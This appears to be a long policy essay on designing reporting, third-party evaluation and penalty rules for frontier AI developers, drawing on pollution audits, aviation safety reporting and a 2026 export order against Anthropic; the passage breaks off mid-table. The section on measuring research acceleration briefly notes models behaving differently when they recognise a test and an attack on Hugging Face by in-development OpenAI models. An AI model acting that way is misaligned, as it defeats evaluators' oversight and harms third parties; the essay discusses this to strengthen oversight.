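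Suppose a developer's framework requires it to pause autonomous research when the compute share reaches 60%, and a pause costs $2 billion. Truthfully reporting 61% brings no fine, but it shows the regulator that the pause is due, so the developer saves $2 billion by reporting 59%. The scheme separates truthful reports from fines but not from restrictions, so a developer still gains by under-reporting if the restriction is expensive enough.

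The group has reasons to accept this. It wants enforceable safety standards as well as information, and a framework that the company could ignore after reporting a breach would be worthless. A drafter could preserve both enforcement and information by making the pause, like any firm stop, depend on what an examiner finds, and using the developer's report only to decide when to send an examiner. The developer would then gain less by understating its capabilities, provided that examiners also visited on a regular schedule. If they came only after a report of high capabilities, the developer could keep them away by under-reporting.

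### The case for leaving it voluntary

IFP agrees that the information is valuable but does not want the law to require it. It wants employees to press their leaders to publish, and industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum to make publication normal again. It points out that OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture, training and data in detail in 2020, and that Google published detailed scaling laws in 2022. IFP thinks the leading American and Chinese companies are already familiar with most industry-wide technical measures, so publishing them would reveal little. It argues that the public interest in company-level figures on automation outweighs their commercial sensitivity.

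One advantage of a voluntary system is that companies aren't forced to publish, and regulators don't gain a compulsory filing system that a later administration might misuse. IFP lists avoiding such a system among its criteria for good policy.

Another of its criteria is to avoid putting more cautious companies at a disadvantage, which voluntary disclosure does badly. If one developer publishes a high automation figure and its rivals publish nothing, the candid developer faces hostile headlines and questions from Congress, while its rivals look less advanced than they may be. Polinsky and Shavell's model of product risks predicts this kind of selective silence. Compulsory filing at least makes every developer report the same kinds of figures on the same day.

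IFP does support mandatory incident reports, and thinks the AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would be effective in getting them to the government. The bill would require developers to report an internal model that has shown, unprompted, that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. Capability measures and incidents therefore already overlap, and a developer that expects trouble from reporting a capability measure will be no more willing to file an incident report.

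### A handful of developers cannot be anonymous

NASA can protect a pilot by removing the pilot's name from a report, because thousands of other pilots could have written the same one. This cannot work for AI developers, because readers could identify the developer from a description of a cluster with several hundred thousand chips or of a model's unusual behaviour.

Even an industry average can reveal one company's figure. Suppose a government publishes that four developers devote an average of 20% of their research compute to autonomous work, so their shares add up to 80%. If three have announced shares of 10%, 12% and 15%, anyone can work out that the fourth is at 43%. An average weighted by compute would make the fourth share harder to calculate, but rivals have good estimates of each other's compute. The government could publish broad ranges or wait a year, but either would make the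 figures less useful to the public.

The regulator also needs the name to check a report against the developer's earlier filings and invoices. An AI reporting rule therefore has to rely on legal limits on what officials may do with an identified filing. That requires more trust from developers than NASA needs from the people who report to it, because NASA removes their names.

### What happened to Anthropic in June 2026

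A promise from one agency gives developers little protection if another agency can act on the same information. The US government gave developers reason to worry about this on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both products used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use and Mythos was for a small group of trusted organisations.

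The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States, could use either model. The letter arrived at 5:21pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10pm it had withdrawn both models from everyone. The two sides disagree about what happened in the hours before the letter. An Anthropic source described a 1pm call with a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat, while an official said the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)).

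The letter relied on export law, not on any AI reporting rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies its two grounds as a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. The firm calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented and notes that Commerce had long treated remote access to software as outside export control. The controls lasted 18 days. According to a letter seen by Reuters and reported by DW, Commerce lifted them after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively.

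The immediate trigger for the order came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon's researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive then raised the finding with White House officials, on a call about something else, and afterwards with the Treasury secretary. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also traces the order to Amazon's findings. On this evidence, the order followed an outsider's test of a released product, and no compulsory filing was involved.

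Anthropic's earlier candour may have contributed indirectly. It had said repeatedly that its Mythos-class models were too good at hacking for general release. It had also given the government a list of 111 organisations that would get access to Mythos. Officials approved the list, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the longer list damaged officials' trust, partly because it included a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of links to China. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

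No public document shows whether Anthropic's disclosures about its models' capabilities contributed to the order. Officials may have objected to the wider access itself rather than to anything Anthropic told them about it. The government published neither the order nor its reasons, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted at the time, and Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

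This uncertainty can discourage other developers from reporting. They have seen a rival lose two products in one evening, under a law written for other purposes, after sharing a good deal with the government. They cannot rule out that sharing less would have been safer. Anthropic nevertheless promised to share more when the controls ended, including earlier access to new models and quick notice of significant jailbreaks, which are techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards. Its published commitments do not limit how officials may use what they learn.

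### Make the promise hard to break

Most of the benefit of information-only reporting depends on whether companies believe that their reports won't lead to penalties or new duties. In the running example, suppose the reporting law attaches no duties at all, but a developer with a true index of 52 believes that reporting 52 instead of 49 raises the chance of a separate order by ten percentage points. If such an order would cost $2 billion, the lie saves $200 million on average. With a 3% chance of detection, deterring the lie takes a penalty of about $6.7 billion. If the developer thinks a truthful report raises the chance of an order by only one percentage point, the saving falls to $20 million and a penalty of about $670 million is enough.

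The promise should bind every federal agency and cover information derived from a filing as well as the filing itself. A rule that bound only the agency that receives the report would not have restrained Commerce in June. But a company should not be able to protect its records by mentioning them in a report. If an agency learns the same fact from a customer, a published test or a routine inspection, it should be free to act, but it should have to show where the fact came from.

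The statute should also name a recipient that has no power to punish. Linda Connell, a former director of ASRS, told AOPA that pilots trusted the system partly because legislation specified NASA rather than just any third party outside the FAA. By contrast, IFP reports that the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would send confidential reports on internal use to the Commerce Department, which issued the June order. IFP would also like the department's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to inform export-control policy on AI products. That makes sense for export policy, but it would make CAISI a worse recipient for candid reports.

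Officials who leak a filing or pass it to an enforcement agency should face penalties of their own, as they do in Denmark. The terms protecting filings also have to be public. In August the White House reportedly finished a voluntary framework for frontier models but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in a statement that the government planned to share it only with a small set of AI companies (Rocco, *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*). Without the text, Congress and the press can't tell when an official breaks any protections it contains.

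No government will promise to ignore an emergency, and developers would not believe such a promise. ASRS openly excludes accidents and crimes, so pilots know before they write which reports will go to investigators. An AI rule could have a similarly short list of exceptions, such as an imminent attack or a model that has escaped its developer's control. Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed letting named senior officials halt a developer's work at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. If that had been the government's only power in June, it would have had to go to court by the Monday evening. Congress would still have to stop agencies from using export law to get around the limit.

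A later Congress could repeal all of this. The FAA's promise has lasted since the 1970s partly because pilots, airlines and the FAA came to depend on the reports, and no comparable group depends on AI reports yet. Developers will probably put little trust in the promise in its first years, whatever the statute contains.

### What a government can do with protected reports

Critics may object that information is useless if nobody is allowed to act on it. If a developer reports that AI now does nearly all of its research and the regulator can only file the report away, the public is no safer.

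ASRS shows that officials can act on a hazard without acting against the person who reported it. When pilots complained that mirrors at a solar power plant in the California desert were blinding them, ASRS issued an alert. The complaints also reached the state's energy commission, and the mirrors were eventually repositioned. By 2016 ASRS had issued more than 6,200 safety alerts, none of which required the FAA to know which pilot had reported what.

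A government that learned of a sharp rise in AI research automation could respond in many ways without acting against the developer that reported it. It could hire more testers, speed up work on its own cyber defences, warn hospitals and banks to patch their software, or open talks with other governments. It could also write new rules for the whole industry. Developers would foresee those rules and might understate their figures to delay them, but each would bear only part of the burden, and lawmakers would consider its report alongside several others.

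The objection is strongest when the danger lies inside the reporting company and cannot wait for a general rule. In that case, the regulator should use the filing to decide where to look, then act on what its examiners find. If examiners need ten working days to confirm a figure, and research is moving at five times its earlier pace, the company will make about ten weeks' worth of progress at the old pace before anyone can intervene. Examiners already stationed at the company could confirm the figure in a day or two, so the government can safely promise immunity only if it also pays for people who can check.

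Information-only reporting works best for things outsiders cannot verify, such as a developer's own estimate of its acceleration, its forecasts for the next quarter and its accounts of near misses. Duties can still increase with the compute share and other auditable figures.

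## Have someone else do the measuring

A government can safely protect a company's truthful reports if it has another way to learn the facts. Third-party measurement is one way, as long as the company can't control or dismiss the measurer. Most audits don't meet this condition. A company usually chooses and pays its own auditor, so an auditor known for harsh reports loses customers.

### When factories stopped hiring their own auditors

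Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each plant hired its own auditor. As safeguards, an auditor could work for the same plant for only three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that typically cost about 40,000 to do properly, which suggests that many auditors weren't taking all the readings.

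Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested another arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. They took all 473 plants that were subject to these audits around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. For 2009 and 2010 they put 233 plants, chosen at random, under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

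- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

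Under the old system, the reports were badly wrong. For the fine particles that boilers emit, auditors reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, while back-checks found 59% above it. Auditors placed 73% of their readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. So the clustering just below the limit came from the auditors, not from plants that had cut emissions just enough to comply. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

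The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. But some false reporting remained, since auditors in the new system still put 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average, mainly because the dirtiest plants discharged less into the water. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times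 the limit. Better measurement changed behaviour where a high reading was likely to bring a severe penalty. Under information-only reporting, a drafter should expect better measurement to improve the government's knowledge but not, by itself, the developers' precautions.

The four changes came as a package, and the sample was too small to test them separately, so nobody knows how much each contributed. The bonuses started a year late, which provides some separate evidence of their effect. Reported pollution had been falling and jumped when they began, though something else could have changed at the same time. The parts also probably depend on each other. An auditor can accept higher pay and still misreport if nobody checks the work, and back-checks do little if plants can still choose a lenient auditor. A legislature that adopts only the central pool therefore can't cite Gujarat as evidence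 that it will work.

The new system in the experiment also didn't reduce one form of under-reporting, which is filing no audit at all. In each year, roughly 30% of the plants in each group didn't file. Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old system, these included especially dirty plants. For AI, this means that an evaluator needs a right to enter without the developer's invitation.

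### China automated its monitors, and cities found a way round

Chinese city officials win promotion partly by meeting environmental targets, and they used to report their own air quality to the central government. Starting in 2012, the government connected monitoring stations to a national network that transmitted readings in real time. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) compares readings from 654 stations in 123 cities before and after the day of the change. The instruments that measured PM10 (particles up to ten micrometres across) stayed the same, but local officials could no longer drop the most polluted hours or send in a lower number.

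Reported PM10 immediately rose by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average reading after the change. Satellite measurements showed no jump, so the air had not become dirtier. Under-reporting also varied greatly between cities. Greenstone and colleagues found clear signs of it in 33 of the 74 cities they could examine individually, and it was worse in poorer and more polluted places. A regulator that added a third to every self-reported figure would have treated honest cities unfairly and still underestimated pollution in the cities that under-reported most.

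Automation protected the data only after it left the sensor, so some officials interfered with the air being sampled. They sprayed water near the stations, and in Xi'an they stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. In 2016 the central government transferred the stations from the cities to six private firms, which it chose by tender and paid itself. It spread each firm's stations across several provinces to make it harder for the firm to grow close to any group of local officials.

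Cities undermined this third-party measurement by offering the monitoring firms other work. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that after the reform, cities became 16.6 percentage points more likely to give their own monitoring firm a separate contract, from a base of 12.5%. The effect came from cities whose leaders were young enough to be promoted. After such a contract, the firm's stations reported cleaner air, but satellites detected no change. By the study's rough estimate, collusion in these cities undid at least 65% of the improvement from the reform, and possibly all of it.

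A rule on who pays the evaluation fee is too narrow, because developers can also offer an evaluator consulting work, free computing power, a partnership or a job. The rule should also ban all other business between a developer and its assigned evaluator during the assignment and for a few years afterwards.

### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The FAA has long let aircraft makers' employees approve designs on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft better than any official could. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that replacing them would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion.

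By then two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a faulty reading. Boeing had a financial reason to present MCAS as a minor change, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the regulator required simulator training for pilots who already flew the older 737.

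The House transportation committee's September 2020 final report found that some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of problems and did not pass them on. In a 2012 simulator test, for example, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, a delay that Boeing's analysis treated as potentially catastrophic. The committee also obtained a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of the representatives who answered perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing decided these employees' pay and promotion, even though they had a legal duty to the public.

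Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the people who act on its behalf at makers of large aircraft, a choice it had largely left to the companies. It must also assign its own advisers to these people. The Act penalises supervisors who interfere with the work done on the FAA's behalf and requires companies to disclose safety-critical information. It also limits what the FAA can delegate before checking a company's assumptions about how pilots will react.

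The representatives stayed on the company payroll. An expert panel created by the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about salaries and furloughs. An AI rule that let a developer's safety team certify the company's figures would have the same weakness. That team should help outsiders find the evidence, but its certification shouldn't count as third-party measurement.

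### The terms on which AI evaluators get in

Outside evaluators of unreleased AI models mostly rely on the developer's consent, and California's law doesn't require a developer to use any.

The most informative account of the usual terms is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier agreements, but they retained considerable power:

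- A company could leave at any time before it approved the release of its information, and METR would not disclose that it had ever taken part.
- A company could remove or anonymise any non-public fact about itself. METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the fact highly relevant to its conclusions.
- METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response.

METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement. It set a fairly high bar for disputing redactions and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, though a regulator would need them to find out which developer was ahead.

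In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators more access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to "ongoing, employee-like access" for evaluators, who would check its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. The full commitment appears in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), an essay that concludes METR is not. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge on 12 September. Evaluators told TechCrunch that they welcomed the offers but wanted the details settled, ideally in law, according to a Ukrainian report, *Anthropic та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки* (Сизов, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (The News International, 2026) describes a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that set out conditions for the companies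 to meet.

One of the main disputes was over the right to publish. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports Reuters' finding that both companies sought control over what evaluators could publish. OpenAI defended cutting material as a way to protect confidential information, and Anthropic acknowledged that it approved reports from new evaluators.

Two days after that account appeared, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the six evaluators can publish their conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). OpenAI signed agreements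 with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), calls the assessors credible partners but argues that the arrangement does not provide the employee-level access Altman promised.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to a White House deadline of 31 December 2026 for hiring an external auditor, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The pledge is voluntary, each company hires its own auditor, and the audits have no completion deadline. This is close to Gujarat's system before the experiment, except that Gujarat's plants were legally required to file.

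### Who tests, who chooses, who pays and who publishes

The table compares the arrangements so far with one that a drafter could put into law.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the tester | Who pays | Who controls what comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The auditor, who wanted to be hired again |
| Gujarat, new system | Researchers, at random | A central pool | The auditor, subject to back-checks |
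| METR's pilot | METR and the company, by agreement | METR takes no fee; companies supply access | METR, but companies could redact or leave |
| METR inside Anthropic | Anthropic | METR takes no fee | METR, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
| A statutory scheme | The regulator, from an accredited list | A levy on developers | The regulator gets everything; companies can contest what the public sees |

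An evaluator also has an incentive to report truthfully only if it expects to lose more by understating a figure than it gains. Suppose a developer's business is worth $20 million in future profit to an evaluator, and the developer will drop the evaluator after an unwelcome report. If there is a 20% chance of a back-check and a 50% chance that the back-check exposes an understated figure, the evaluator has a 10% chance of being caught. Deterring it would take a loss of $200 million, which is more than most evaluators are worth. If a regulator assigns and pays the evaluator, it loses no business by filing an unwelcome report, and the threat of losing accreditation is probably enough to deter it.

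Taking no fee only partly solves the problem. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies have given it access and free use of their models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. An organisation that studies frontier models needs access to them, so a company that can withdraw access has much the same power as one that can withhold a fee. The law should give an accredited evaluator access for a fixed term and let only the regulator end it early.

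Money is not the main obstacle to independent evaluation. A levy of 0.1% of research compute spending would raise $6 million a year from a developer that spends $6 billion, enough for a dozen evaluators at $500,000 each. Current funding is much less orderly. When Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator in September, each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report.

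Anthropic says evaluators should have the necessary expertise, be independent of the company they evaluate, and hold no equity in it. Accenture is a difficult case because it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and in December 2025 it formed a joint business group with Anthropic to promote Claude to them. Nothing suggests Accenture has softened a finding. But the monitoring firms in China also had other business with the cities they monitored, and a rule based on that experience would bar Accenture from this assignment.

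Random assignment would work less well for AI than it did in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms were active in the first year. Only a few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and they need months to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when an auditor has much to learn about its client. A regulator could assign an evaluator for two or three years and let the developer object to a specific conflict of interest but not choose the replacement.

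The simplest rule for publication is that the regulator receives the full report at the same time as the company. The company would then have, say, ten working days to request deletions from the public version to protect security or trade secrets, and the regulator would decide. The public version should state how many passages were removed and whether any of them affects the conclusions. The start and end of every assignment should also be public, so that no company can quietly end one after unwelcome early results.

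### Government testers and an industry body

CAISI (the US government's AI testing centre) and Britain's AI Security Institute already test some models before release. Taxpayers fund them, so they don't depend on developers for income, and they can use classified knowledge about weapons. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI reported that both institutes tested GPT-5's cyber, biological and chemical capabilities. Neither institute's listed work covered AI research. No outside evaluator had continuous access for more than three weeks, though some received early versions of the model and versions without the usual safety training.

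Government testers have had access by agreement, so a developer that dislikes their questions can cooperate less. CAISI, the U.S. testing office, is also part of the Commerce Department, which issued the June order against Anthropic. The testing office should instead be in an agency without enforcement powers, as should the recipient of the filings.

Some companies would prefer an industry body. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed one that would test advanced models before release. The idea comes from a July essay by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the federal securities regulator. An industry body would stop any single developer from dismissing its evaluator. But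 if high capability figures bring duties for the whole industry, all the members benefit from low ones, so a government agency would still have to run the back-checks.

A drafter also has to specify how thorough the measuring should be. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026), whose lead author used to run policy research at OpenAI, proposes four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from a time-limited audit of a particular system to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, partly because the techniques for the highest level aren't ready. These levels are sensible for general safety claims but probably too low for a figure that triggers expensive duties, because the developer then has a direct reason to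 deceive the auditor.

### Research acceleration has no smokestack

AI research is harder to measure than emissions from a chimney, where one inspector can take a reading and another can repeat it ten days later. Most of the difficulties favour a developer that wants a low number.

Testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do, a problem researchers call under-elicitation. This makes the model look weaker than it is, unless it has memorised the answers. Performance depends on the instructions, tools and computing time a model gets. Suppose a duty applies to any model that can complete half of a set of research tasks. Outside testers with two weeks and basic software see a model complete 40%, while the developer's engineers, who have spent months improving their software, see it complete 60%. The developer then escapes the duty, even though nobody has lied.

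Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as one reason that testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough. It adds that serious risks can arise from internal use long before then, and that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. Apollo evaluates models and hopes to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the paper's conclusion, but the point about timing is hard to dispute. The July attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI models that were still in development, so testing them shortly before release would have been too late.

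To reduce these problems, the rules should require the developer to give testers the software its own researchers use and to disclose the best score it has recorded on each named test. The higher of the testers' score and the developer's score should count. Testers should also see versions of the model saved during training. Adam Gleave, who heads the research group FAR.AI, told TechCrunch that comparing these versions would show when a worrying behaviour appeared, and that testers could check a company's account against its transcripts and logs.

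One kind of back-check is easier for AI models than for smoke, which disperses before a second inspector arrives. A different team can run the same test on the same saved model months later. It can also confirm that the developer supplied the right model by comparing the file's digital fingerprint with that of the model that does most of the company's internal work. Without this comparison, an evaluator has to trust the company's word about which model is the strongest.

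Research acceleration is hard to back-check because it depends on how fast the same research would have gone without AI. An evaluator could estimate this with an experiment that randomly assigns half of 200 research tasks to staff working with AI and half to staff working without it, then compares the times. If a task takes two hours with AI and six without, the experiment would add 400 hours of work for the company, which is manageable. But some tasks would be impossible without AI, and speeding up tasks doesn't necessarily speed up overall progress by the same amount. The experiment would therefore give a better estimate than a staff survey, but not one good enough to trigger a large duty by itself.

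Evaluators therefore also need the underlying records. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the material METR saw when reviewing Anthropic's February report on automated research: five passages left out of the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic's staff had written all of this material. It let METR judge whether the company's argument held together, but it was not an independent measurement. An evaluator who draws a random sample from the compute logs can find things that nobody at the company chose to write down.

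Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a related point in its title. Giving evaluators access doesn't ensure that a second team could reproduce their results. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, likewise told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A rule should require evaluators to record their method before they see the results, so that the team doing the back-check knows what to repeat.

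### Inspectors who stay

If problems can arise at any point in training, an inspector who visits once a year will miss most of them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, and large banks have supervisors who work on their premises. Amodei cited the bank supervisors as a precedent for Anthropic's commitment, but the commitment is weaker because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

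Statutory residents at an AI developer would have standing access to compute logs, saved models and internal messages about them, and could interview staff without a manager present. They would confirm the quarterly figures and could also notice when the company had stopped measuring something. An outside auditor sees only the figures that exist, while a resident who attends research meetings would hear that a team had abandoned its automation survey and could ask why.

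Residents who stay too long at one company can lose their independence. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had the Columbia professor David Beim lead an internal review of its supervision before the financial crisis. The review found that examiners had become too deferential to the banks where they worked, and one interviewee said the change was visible within weeks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits this by moving its residents to another site after at most seven years. In AI, two years would be a better limit, because the industry is small and residents will receive job offers from the companies they inspect. Banning residents from accepting these offers for two years after they leave the job would help, though the government would have to pay them enough to make up for it.

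### Secrecy, capacity and capture

Developers' most serious objection is that any outsider with deep access could leak model weights, training methods or plans to a rival or a foreign government. Anthropic says it shows evaluators material that it won't publish because publishing it would endanger security and commercial secrets. The METR team works in the company's offices on the company's equipment, so sensitive files needn't leave the building. But a company that owns an evaluator's laptop may be able to see which files the evaluator opens and prepare its explanations in advance. Residents should read company data on company machines but keep their notes on a device that the regulator supplies. They can usually test the most sensitive material, such as the weights, without copying it.

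Evaluators' limited capacity is a harder problem. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026. Six evaluators who each read a thousand decisions a day would need more than 450 years to review that month. They will have to work from samples and let AI read most of the logs, and the best AI for this may be the developer's own. An evaluator should use at least one model from another company, and people should read a random part of the sample without seeing what the models concluded.

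Qualified people are also scarce. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports widespread questions about the state of the science and the field's independence. If every developer needs a team at once, the rule may produce many superficial audits. A drafter can start with the few companies that have the highest auditable figures and have compute and payroll checked first, since ordinary forensic accountants can do much of that, then bring in the full team of model experts later. The cost need not be prohibitive. Duflo and colleagues estimate that Gujarat's reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, though they call the numbers far from definitive. Of the costs of cutting pollution, they counted only what plants spent on equipment.

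The same shortage makes capture more likely, because most people who understand frontier models have worked, studied or lived with people who build them. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that some of those employees work in the same building as METR. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic. This is a serious criticism, but applying those rules today would exclude much of the field's expertise and leave the work to general consultants, whose ties to AI companies are commercial rather than personal.

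A better response is to assume that any single evaluator may be biased and to make that bias detectable. METR, for example, published both the original and updated versions of its review of Anthropic's February report, with an appendix on how they differ, so readers can see where its opinion changed. METR can't provide an independent check on itself, so the regulator should add a team of back-checkers from a different organisation to repeat a random fifth of the work. The back-checkers might not stay honest either. Duflo and colleagues followed their plants for only two years and warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. Rotating both teams, and occasionally asking a government institute to repeat a back-check, would make collusion harder to sustain.

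## Set penalties for false reports

When an evaluator exposes a false figure, the penalty must leave the developer worse off than if it had reported the truth. The maximum fines in California and New York are far too low to do this once expensive duties depend on the figures. But a huge fine for every wrong number would make developers afraid to measure, so a drafter should first decide which offenses deserve which penalties.

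### Lies, careless errors and missing records

A developer that reports 49 when its own records show 52 has lied, and its penalty should be large enough to meet the truth-telling condition. The regulator has to prove what the developer knew, and the best evidence is usually a second figure the developer used elsewhere, such as in a budget or board paper.

Careless errors need a smaller penalty. Suppose the developer leaves a data centre out of its compute total and reports 49 in good faith. It should pay for the duties it avoided, with interest, plus a charge larger than the cost of proper checking. If duties rise by $10 million per index point, as they do on the running example's slope, the avoided duties come to $30 million. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* argues that penalizing both negligent and deliberate misreporting would give developers a strong reason to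 build sound reporting processes.

Some developers will claim their false reports were honest mistakes, so the regulator should check whether the errors tend to go in the same direction over time. If honest mistakes are equally likely to be high or low, the chance that eight quarterly figures in a row are too low is 1 in 256. A biased method could also produce that pattern, but a careful company would have noticed the bias long before the eighth quarter.

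The regulator shouldn't have to prove intent to penalize missing measurements or records. A daily fine is enough for an ordinary gap, provided that the regulator assumes the missing figure is at the top of the scale until the developer supplies it. Deliberate destruction needs a heavier penalty. If the fine is $1 billion for a proven lie but only $1 million for lost logs, a developer under investigation has a strong incentive to destroy its logs. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shredded documents about its client Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

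California and New York both fine developers that fail to send a required document. But the only records that AGORA's copy of California's statute expressly requires developers to keep are the passages they redact from published documents, which they must hold for five years. A developer could delete its compute logs every month without breaking that rule.

### What the current fines can deter

California bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their own frameworks. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue. New York has the same ban, with a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the New York State Senate's text. A false figure for research automation might not break either law unless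 it also misled the state about one of these subjects.

Both states had considered much larger fines. In California, amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and added the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, according to a State Assembly analysis. New York's rewrite reduced its fines from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York has a separate penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, for failing to file or correct a statement of a developer's ownership and contacts, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*.

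The EU can fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. These fines cover both intentional and negligent breaches, including supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The AI Act's maximum for misleading national authorities is lower, at €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*.

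The table applies these maximums to the developer in the running example that reports 49 when its true index is 52. It has a 3% chance of being caught. The lie saves it $30 million if duties rise along the slope, or $400 million if they all begin at 50.

| Rule | Maximum fine | Average cost of the lie |
|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | $30,000 |
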